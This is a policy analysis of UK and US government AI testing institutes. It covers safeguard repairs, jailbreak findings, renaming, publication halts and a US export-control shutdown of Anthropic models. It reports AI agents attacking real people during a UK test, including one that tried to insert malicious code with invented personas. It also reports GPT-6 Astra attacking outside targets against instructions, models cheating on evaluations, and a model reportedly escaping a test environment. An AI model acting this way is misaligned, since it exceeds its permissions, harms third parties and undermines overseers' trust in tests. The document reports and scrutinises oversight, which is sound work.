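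Cost would limit how far the institutes could adopt the scheme. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The American institute's $10 million a year would pay for 17 to 33 audits at the lowest level, if it spent the money on nothing else. This is one reason to use private auditors, as the proposal does. Several of its co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems and might gain from the demand for audits. The proposal calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties, and at AAL-3 it would forbid audited companies from paying for the work.

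## Do the tests change what is released?

The main reply to the charge that testing implies endorsement is that testers who cannot block a release can still get faults fixed. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, made this case in December 2025, when he described working with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used," according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

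A repair after launch still protects users, but less than one made before launch, because until the repair they have a faulty product that the test may have reassured them about.

### The repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic reported

The most detailed public accounts of repairs are OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published on the same day in September 2025. The accounts cover security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and weaknesses in both companies' safeguards.

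| What the institutes tested | Kind of fault | Found before launch? | Repair | Who gives the details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent (US institute) | Two security flaws that could let an attacker take over a user's session | No | Within one business day | OpenAI |
| Biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (UK institute) | More than a dozen reported weaknesses in filters, monitoring and product settings | Some probably were | Software fixes, better enforcement and retrained filters, without dates | OpenAI |
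| Jailbreak filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (both institutes) | Several ways past the filters | Some were | One group patched, one redesign, other improvements, without dates | Anthropic |

ChatGPT Agent is the clearest case. The US institute used its early access to learn how the system worked, but its testers attacked the version already on sale. They found that an attacker could, in some circumstances, control the computer systems the agent could access and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. Their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI repaired a serious fault quickly, but only after customers had started using the product.

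Accounts differ on who first thought the flaws could not be exploited. OpenAI wrote that the government testers thought so until they did further analysis. CyberScoop attributed the mistake to OpenAI's engineers. If CyberScoop is right, the testers corrected an error that the company might not have corrected itself, which would make this a stronger case for outside testing. OpenAI's version is probably more reliable, since the company took part in the work and CyberScoop was reporting on the company's account.

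The British work on biological safeguards started in May 2025, before ChatGPT Agent came out in July and GPT-5 in August. The UK institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. This went on for months, with roughly weekly meetings, so OpenAI probably made at least some of the repairs before launch. Repeated testing also showed the testers whether a repair had worked. By the end, according to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger, and anyone trying to develop a general way around them would probably have triggered enough warnings to get banned.

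The number of reports may overstate the danger, though. Unlike criminals, the testers had information about the safeguards, and OpenAI had switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts. Some of the weaknesses would have been much harder for an ordinary attacker to find.

Anthropic described the largest product change that either company credited to the institutes. Both institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that detect and block jailbreaks. They found faults including a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different harmful requests. In response, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than just blocking that method. It didn't say when it made the change or whether any model went on sale in the meantime. It was still using another, more recent jailbreak to improve its filters.

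### How much can a company's own account prove?

The institutes mostly referred readers to the companies instead of confirming the details themselves. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* praised the access the UK institute had received and listed no faults or repairs. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credited the US institute's work with "concrete security improvements" and also referred readers to the two company posts.

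The institutes are unlikely to have recommended accounts they thought were badly wrong. But they depend on the companies for access, and would find it awkward to publicly correct a small exaggeration in a company's blog post.

The accounts are weak evidence even if they are entirely true, because the companies chose what to include. OpenAI described several kinds of fixes that followed from "some" of the British reports, but didn't clearly say whether every report led to one. Anthropic gave examples but no total. If the companies fixed 14 serious faults, they could have published the same posts whether the testers found 15 or 60, though the system would be working well only in the first case.

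It is also hard to know what would have happened without the institutes. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns on its biological safeguards, as well as work with other outside partners. Some of those testers might have found the same weaknesses soon afterwards. The two flaws in ChatGPT Agent are better evidence that the institutes contributed something distinct, because OpenAI described the attack as novel and said finding it took an unusual combination of skills.

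The testers' own measurements are better evidence that safeguards improved, because they don't depend on a company's description of its own repairs. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the time the UK institute's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. But these measurements can't show how much of the improvement came from the institute's advice and how much from the companies' other work.

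### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the original Mythos model, on 7 April 2026 and limited access to organisations in Project Glasswing. After the announcement, the UK institute (AISI) published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

The testers first gave Mythos Preview separate hacking challenges like those in the 2024 joint reports. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

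The institute then tested whether Mythos Preview could combine such skills in a long attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The institute expected Mythos Preview to do better with a larger computing budget.

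The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and the model lost nothing by setting off security alerts. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. The model failed to complete a second simulation, which focused on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment.

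None of this seems to have determined who could use the model. The institute's post didn't recommend limits on access to the model. Its practical advice was that possible victims should install security updates, control access to their systems and keep good logs. Anthropic's restrictions were already in place when the institute published the results.

The institute's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a few weeks later also suggests that the developers decided for themselves. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the institute's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. (The lower figure for Mythos Preview presumably comes from a different selection of tasks.) GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 for general use, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations.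 If the British results had determined access, two models with such similar scores would probably have faced similar limits.

The institute might have given Anthropic its findings privately before the announcement, and Anthropic might have taken them into account. But neither has said that the findings led to the restrictions, so the public evidence suggests that the restrictions were Anthropic's own decision.

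### The August 2026 incident

The simulated hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 targeted real software developers was also a failure by the UK institute. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and discovered that the AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published a week later, states that this happened in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, although the testers had run them a fairly similar number of times (43 and 35).

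In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem, and its investigation found no resulting harm.

The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not broken out of a sealed system. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The institute admitted that it had accepted this risk with weaker models and hadn't reconsidered it quickly enough. It had no monitoring designed to follow the exercise live, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable unless it went beyond the permitted targets.

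The software developer Simon Willison thought the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. AISI had also seen a warning sign in its evaluations of hacking ability. It had found models cheating in all of them, and reported this in a post on 21 July, four days before the unsanctioned actions began.

The report is good evidence that the institute will publish findings that embarrass it as well as developers. The choice to publish was not entirely free, because the agents had left traces on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and at least one outsider had noticed the malicious code, so somebody else might well have revealed the incident. But the institute described its own errors in detail when it could have released a short statement blaming the models. It also wrote that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being careful, with no technical barrier that would reliably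 have stopped a more capable agent.

OpenAI separately published an account confirming that two of the 19 events involved its model. So outsiders can compare the tester's version of this failure with a developer's, which they can't do for most of the repairs the companies reported in 2025.

The incident led to more changes at AISI than in the models. AISI promised tighter control of internet access and live monitoring, and in October it published follow-ups on its security and on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. It did not call for any change in either model's availability, and pointed out that the versions it had tested, with filters off, were not on sale.

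### GPT-6 Astra

The institute drew on incidents like this one to design a new test, which it ran on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release, to find out whether Astra would attack outsiders if a permitted task proved too hard. The testers gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. This time the model could not reach any real system, because other AI models simulated everything it tried to contact.

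OpenAI included the main findings in the system card it published with the model on 3 September. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly. In most cases Astra tried to ask for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply, and in some of these cases its reasoning showed that it had recognised the reply as automated.

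The institute's post on 28 September also compared Astra with older models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The 29.2% is much higher than the system card's 12%, perhaps because the institute used a different version of the test or counted differently.

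There is serious doubt about all these figures, because Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and may have been more willing to attack targets it thought were fake. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. The institute didn't think the doubt was a reason to dismiss the results, because in earlier incidents models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking them.

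Customers could read about the British test on launch day, an improvement on 2024. But OpenAI's summary didn't include the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which the institute published 25 days later. OpenAI had justified the release partly by stating that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security restrictions in OpenAI's own evaluations. In one evaluation, a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its staff, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73.

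Both results could be correct. Ordinary coding gives a model much less reason to break the rules than a hacking task it can't solve, so Astra may behave better in ordinary coding and worse in a security test. A company planning to use it for security work would still have wanted to see the British comparison before buying. It isn't clear whether OpenAI already had that comparison at launch.

OpenAI did restrict and monitor Astra, but it mainly gave reasons other than the institute's test. Astra's "Critical" rating rested on tests by OpenAI and Irregular, a private security company. OpenAI had also tightened its internal controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system can pause or end an agent's work if it detects potentially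 serious misbehaviour. This could stop an attack like those in the British simulations, but OpenAI has not presented the monitoring or the limits on access as a response to the institute's test.

The institute published a second test of Astra on 1 December, along with results for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The test used a better-protected simulated network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

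According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. But the models had their safeguards disabled and faced no human defenders, and an error in the network gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended.

By then GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's response that the institute had tested a pre-release version. The company added that it had launched the model with stricter safeguards against the riskier kinds of hacking help, and that customers had to pass a further security review for wider access. These measures may well reduce the danger the institute measured, but OpenAI didn't claim that the British results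 had prompted them.

The results did reach people who could act on them. The Prime Minister received them before publication, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security authority, used them to urge organisations to improve their defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists the NCSC's advice, which includes fixing known weaknesses within hours and taking old systems offline if their owners can't monitor them properly. Testing can therefore help organisations such as hospitals protect their networks, even if it doesn't change what OpenAI sells.

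### Has a finding ever delayed a launch?

Neither the institutes nor the developers appear to have publicly attributed a delayed or cancelled launch to an institute's finding.

The nearest candidate is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 and then shelved. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian article about the British test, states that OpenAI suspended the launch because of this kind of behaviour, but gives no source. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), attributed the decision to the company's own tests, in which the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. The news came out on the same day as the institute's post about GPT-6 Astra, and the British finding may have made OpenAI take the problem more seriously. But the post was about a different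 model, and OpenAI's own tests could explain the decision without any British influence.

The institutes' documented influence is therefore on safeguards. Developers have strengthened filters and repaired a product after hearing from government testers, sometimes before launch, but there is no public example of testers persuading a company to delay a release.

Some of the institutes' influence could be private. Suppose testers warn a company about a serious fault, and it postpones an unannounced launch by three weeks to fix it. The company has little reason to tell customers that it nearly released the model with the fault, and the institute may have promised confidentiality. The public sees only a launch, as it would if the company had ignored the warning. The lack of public cases therefore doesn't prove that such delays never happen, though defenders of the institutes need evidence of them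 before counting them as successes.

Testing might also work as a deterrent. A developer that knows a skilled team will attack its safeguards may repair obvious weaknesses before handing over the model. The testers would then find fewer faults, which could make their work seem less useful even though it had prompted the repairs.

An institute could show some of this influence without helping attackers. For each model, it could publish how many serious faults it reported, how many the developer repaired before launch, and whether the repairs held up when retested. In September 2025, AISI published work with the NCSC on adapting the usual procedures for disclosing software flaws to AI safeguards. The counts would be crude, since one flaw that exposes every user matters more than ten that take an expert weeks to exploit. But readers could still tell a developer that repaired nearly everything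 from one that launched with most of the faults in place.

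## What changed when the institutes were renamed?

Both institutes had "Safety" in their names until 2025, when the British government removed it on 14 February and the American government on 3 June. The tests changed little at first. The American institute changed more in 2026, when it lost two directors between April and July and White House officials told it to stop publishing its reports.

### Britain: from "safety" to "security"

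Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new British name at the Munich Security Conference. DSIT said the institute would concentrate on serious risks "with security implications," such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

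Ten days later, Kyle said in a written statement to Parliament that the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit," that the team had always had these priorities, and that other parts of his department dealt with bias. On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the change matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute," but he cited no evidence of what the public expected.

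The UK institute's original remit was broader than security. When ministers launched it in November 2023, they said it would explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Its 2024 note on evaluations still covered models' effects on their users. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit a significant departure from the original mandate. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* (2025) noted that "safety" includes misinformation and effects on society, which "security" mostly leaves out.

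Kyle was closer to the truth about the published tests. The joint reports of 2024 covered biology, cyber, software and safeguards, and had no section on bias or misinformation. So the renaming narrowed the range of tests the institute might have run more than the range it had been publishing.

He also kept the subject that sounds least like ordinary security work, the possibility that models could be dangerous without anyone misusing them. The institute studied this in 2026 when it tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outsiders without instructions. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing, still describes the subjects it covers as critical to "national security and public safety."

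Critics worried about the UK institute's defence ties. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute* (2025) took the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to advanced AI for defence. But Kyle wrote in his letter that the institute would continue to work closely with that laboratory, so the new name may have publicised the relationship more than it changed it.

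### America: from "safety" to "standards and innovation"

The commerce secretary gave a more political reason in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security," and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards." He gave no example of a standard that had limited anyone, and the institute had no power to make binding rules.

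Lutnick kept the voluntary agreements and the tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but gave much more prominence to foreign competition. The institute would now compare American systems with those of "adversary" countries, look for hidden backdoors in the foreign ones and assess who was ahead. It would also "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. These duties are awkward to combine, because an evaluation that finds problems with an American product may hurt the innovation the institute is supposed to enhance.

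Commentators disagreed about how much the announcement changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name." Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. Both could be right, since MacKenzie was describing the institute's work and Carvao the priorities behind it. A year later, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cited two sources who said the institute was still testing advanced models as it had under Biden.

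NIST also removed the word "safety" from the name of a related group, its AI Safety Consortium, in which companies and universities advise on measurement. Yet FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the renamed group has a task group on the bias and limitations of generative tools, so a new name doesn't reliably show which subjects an organisation has dropped.

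### Do the new names reduce over-reading?

Suppose an employer is choosing a hiring tool built on a model that the UK institute has tested. A narrower remit covers fewer of the employer's concerns. The institute's security tests don't show whether the tool treats applicants fairly or invents facts about them. If the employer hears only that the government tested the model "for safety," they may assume that somebody checked these things too.

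The opposite argument is that the old name, "AI Safety Institute", was the misleading one because it suggested broader testing than the institute had published. The published tests had never covered fairness in hiring. The new name, "AI Security Institute", gives an employer at least some reason to ask what else needs checking.

The new British name is a better description, but it can only reduce the risk of people reading too much into the tests if they use it and notice the difference. Journalists often don't. In November 2026, 17 months after the American institute dropped "safety" from its name, an AP headline still called it the "U.S. Center for AI Safety." British and American reporters covering the dispute over access to Mythos 5.1 also wrote of "safety tests" and a "safety testing body." This is understandable, because "safety" is the ordinary word for what most readers care about.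 But an accurate name on the institute's website may do little for a customer who learns about the test from the news.

The American name lacks even this advantage, because "Innovation" doesn't suggest danger. A customer could also easily take "Standards" to mean that a tested model had met a standard, though neither institute has a minimum one.

### The American reports turn to Chinese models

The institutes' joint reports in 2024 covered American models. After the renaming, CAISI's prominent public evaluations covered Chinese models, with American models as the comparison. The AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results.

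The DeepSeek evaluation, released in September 2025, compared three of the Chinese company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In software engineering and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model could match DeepSeek's performance at a 35% lower cost on average.

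The security results were worse for DeepSeek. The testers planted malicious instructions in the material AI agents were given, to see whether the agents would abandon the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed these instructions 12 times as often as agents built on the American models. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

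CAISI's later evaluations were more mixed. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models, while its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap for GLM-5.2, from another Chinese company.

| Date | Chinese model | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind American models in performance, cost and security |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the best models |
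| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025; safeguards and security "mixed" |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the UK institute) | Well behind the best American models at hacking |

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download its weights by 27 July. The institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the launch, which was faster than either of their joint reports of 2024.

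One of the two main tests was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and earns partial credit for reaching milestones. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never reached the most serious milestone, which is running code of its own choice on the target. The best models reached that milestone on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

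In the other main test, The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps needed to take over the simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its average was slightly higher than the 16 steps reached by Claude Opus 4.6, the second-best model in the UK institute's results that April. If the two tests used similar settings, Kimi K3 was a few months behind the best American models when it was described as "significantly below" them.

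### How can a fair test favour domestic products?

An official comparison can flatter one side even if every figure is accurate, depending on what the testers compare. The 8% figure in the DeepSeek evaluation shows that American models mostly resisted one common jailbreak. Less than a year earlier, the same institute had reported that jailbreaks mostly defeated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and methods were different. But a customer who saw only the comparison with DeepSeek might conclude that American safeguards are strong.

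The choice of what to test also matters. Price and popularity are commercial qualities that have little to do with danger. A test for Chinese Communist Party narratives is very likely to find more of them in Chinese models. Such a test might give a useful warning to a newspaper choosing a model, but it wouldn't detect slants that are more common in American models.

A subtler problem with the Kimi K3 assessment is that it reported a weakness in the Chinese model's safeguards without a matching result for the American models. The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. They had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, as they disclosed. That is reasonable for comparing hacking ability, but it left readers unable to tell how well those safeguards would have worked.

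There are good reasons to treat the Chinese model more severely. Once people can download a model's weights, its developer can't fix the copies or ban dangerous users, whereas an American company running its own service can do both. Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, also cites researchers who said that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. But American models had attacked real people from the UK institute's own test systems that same summer, so the problem was not unique to Chinese AI.

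Lutnick's account of the DeepSeek results left out much of their subtlety. He said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." In 2024 the institutes had explicitly denied endorsing any system's capabilities. Now the minister in charge of the American institute was using its results to recommend a whole country's products. He didn't certify any of them as safe, but his statement was very good publicity for the companies selling GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, two of the models in the comparison.

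The testers seem to have been more independent than this suggests. A body that existed only to promote American products would not have written that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, with hacking abilities similar to those of an American model released four months earlier. But it may just be easier for the institute to publish frank reports about companies that don't give it unreleased models, since they have no access to withdraw in protest.

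These reports also appeared while the United States and China were competing for customers for their AI models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), published the same week as the Kimi K3 assessment, observed that Washington and Beijing had spent that week "arguing about whose models we should use."

### Two directors leave and the reports stop

In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as CAISI's director. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. Accounts of the dismissal attribute it to that dispute, and his background can't have been hard to discover before his appointment, although there is a reasonable argument against letting someone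 from one developer run tests on all of them.

His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Khanna's letter refers to reports that the White House had ousted both men. The evidence is weaker for Fall, because a Commerce Department official described his appointment as temporary from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, took over as acting director and still held the post in November.

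Between the two departures, CAISI lost control over what it published. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the president's order of 2 June. (Hindustan Times also ran the story, as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.) The Journal's unnamed sources said that these officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and that the White House had made CAISI remove its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued testing internally.

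OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to keep its role. The likely alternative was testing led by security agencies, which analysts told the Journal might slow down releases. Because that gave OpenAI another good reason to lobby, the lobbying doesn't confirm the suspicion that developers value government testing mainly as an endorsement.

Members of both parties objected. In a letter on 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He particularly valued its public warnings about Chinese models. In August, five Democratic senators criticised "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026), and Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the halt.

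The institute's third name came from a wider policy. In September the president ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," and by October CAISI had become CAISSI. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the Pentagon's AI office also changed its name, with no change to its existing programmes. So the new name isn't evidence that the tests changed. But Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that scientists use the term for AI that surpasses people at everything. If a company says a federal centre for super intelligence tested its product, customers may take the centre's name as praise for the product.

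Control meanwhile moved closer to the White House. Besides the informal reporting that AP described, there was the plan to move three senior officials to the White House. In October CNA carried a report that they would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios to help manage the institute about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which is plausible. But if the reports are right, one of the officials who halted publication would now supervise senior testers. Nobody has produced an example of the White House altering a finding, though an outsider would find it hard to discover one while the findings are unpublished.

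### Why did reports appear after the halt?

The halt was partial. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 report on 8 July, a month after the Journal's story, and published the Kimi K3 assessment with its British counterpart two weeks later. It updated the Kimi page on 12 August, the day before Khanna complained that the White House had blocked CAISI's reports.

The administration has not publicly explained the difference. Officials most likely made an exception for Chinese models, since the AI Action Plan called for evaluations of them and no American company's secrets were at stake. Officials may also have relaxed the halt for a few weeks. British involvement can't fully explain the difference, because CAISI produced the GLM-5.2 report alone.

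Khanna's main complaint was that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, topics it had covered in the DeepSeek evaluation. The Kimi K3 assessment covered only cyber abilities. The Action Plan asked for publication of findings on Chinese censorship "as appropriate," which left officials room to withhold them.

By November, AP was reporting that the institute had stopped publishing its research, though it had still issued some guidance. On 16 October, it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that exceed their instructions during training or testing. According to National Law Review (2026), these include restricting agents' internet access, monitoring agents and shutting them down quickly. The practices are useful to developers, but they don't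 show customers how any particular model behaved when the government tested it.

### What can the public learn without reports?

Without CAISI's reports, the public may learn only that it tested an American model, unless the developer includes the results in its system card. Few results seem to appear there. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had discovered and none from CAISI. The American testers may have found nothing new, or the government may have kept their findings secret, so their involvement gives a customer no good reason to trust the model more.

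Publishing only the Chinese results can mislead customers in a way that publishing nothing would not. If the institute tested five American and five Chinese models, found a serious fault in three of each, and published only the Chinese results, the public record would contain three faulty Chinese models and no faulty American ones. Every published result would be true, but a customer who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the American models were safer.

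### The case for secrecy

Supporters of secrecy can point out that criminals could also use an informative report on a dangerous model, to learn which product is best at breaking into networks and perhaps which safeguards are easiest to get around. Publishing detailed questions and answers about biological weapons would be dangerous whatever the model's score, and publishing the contents of any test makes that test easier to game.

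According to Budd, the president's June order called for "a classified benchmarking process" for cyber abilities and let the director of the NSA decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Budd accepted that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American technology, and he wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, but he objected to losing research that could safely be public.

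The Pentagon has made a similar argument about weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's testing office removed years of public reports from its website. A defence official said adversaries could use AI to combine them into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This concern is serious, because individually harmless reports may reveal much more together. Critics suspected that the Pentagon also wanted less scrutiny, because it had cut the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80% before proposing record spending.

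Secrecy is a bigger problem for AI testing than for weapons testing, because the Pentagon, which buys the weapons, can still read the reports. Most people and companies that buy AI models have no security clearance, so they can't use classified results to choose a model, even results about one they already use.

The strongest security arguments also support withholding details or delaying publication more than they support withholding every result. For example, the UK institute kept its biology findings out of the 2024 joint reports but continued to publish results on how well American models can hack.

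## Can either government now stop a launch?

The American government can stop a launch, at least temporarily. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw two models three days after their launch, and it persuaded OpenAI to keep one of its models from the general public for 13 days. The US institute, then called CAISI, had no power to do either. The pressure came from the Commerce Department and the White House. The British government is not known to have stopped a model's release, and Parliament has not given it a power designed for that.

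| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Who intervened | Commerce Department | White House |
| Legal instrument | Licence requirement under export control law | None, only a request |
| Start | 12 June, three days after launch | 26 June, when the limited release began |
| Effect | Offline for all users | Available to about 20 partners |
| End | Controls lifted on 30 June, Fable back on 1 July | Public release on 9 July |

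### How an export control took Fable 5 offline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were.

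The order barred only foreign nationals from using the two models, but American citizens lost access too. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It switched off both models for everyone, which is why Fable was offline for about 18 days. A company that could identify foreign users might have obeyed the same order and kept selling to Americans.

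The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their method got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

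Anthropic made the comparison with other models itself, and it badly needed the order lifted. There was also a reasonable case for worrying more about Fable than about weaker models, since only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argued that if people could easily jailbreak Fable, the risk to national security might be large enough that a government would intervene if any other technology posed it. Anthropic replied that the Amazon method had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. The government didn't publish evidence that would let an outsider settle this.

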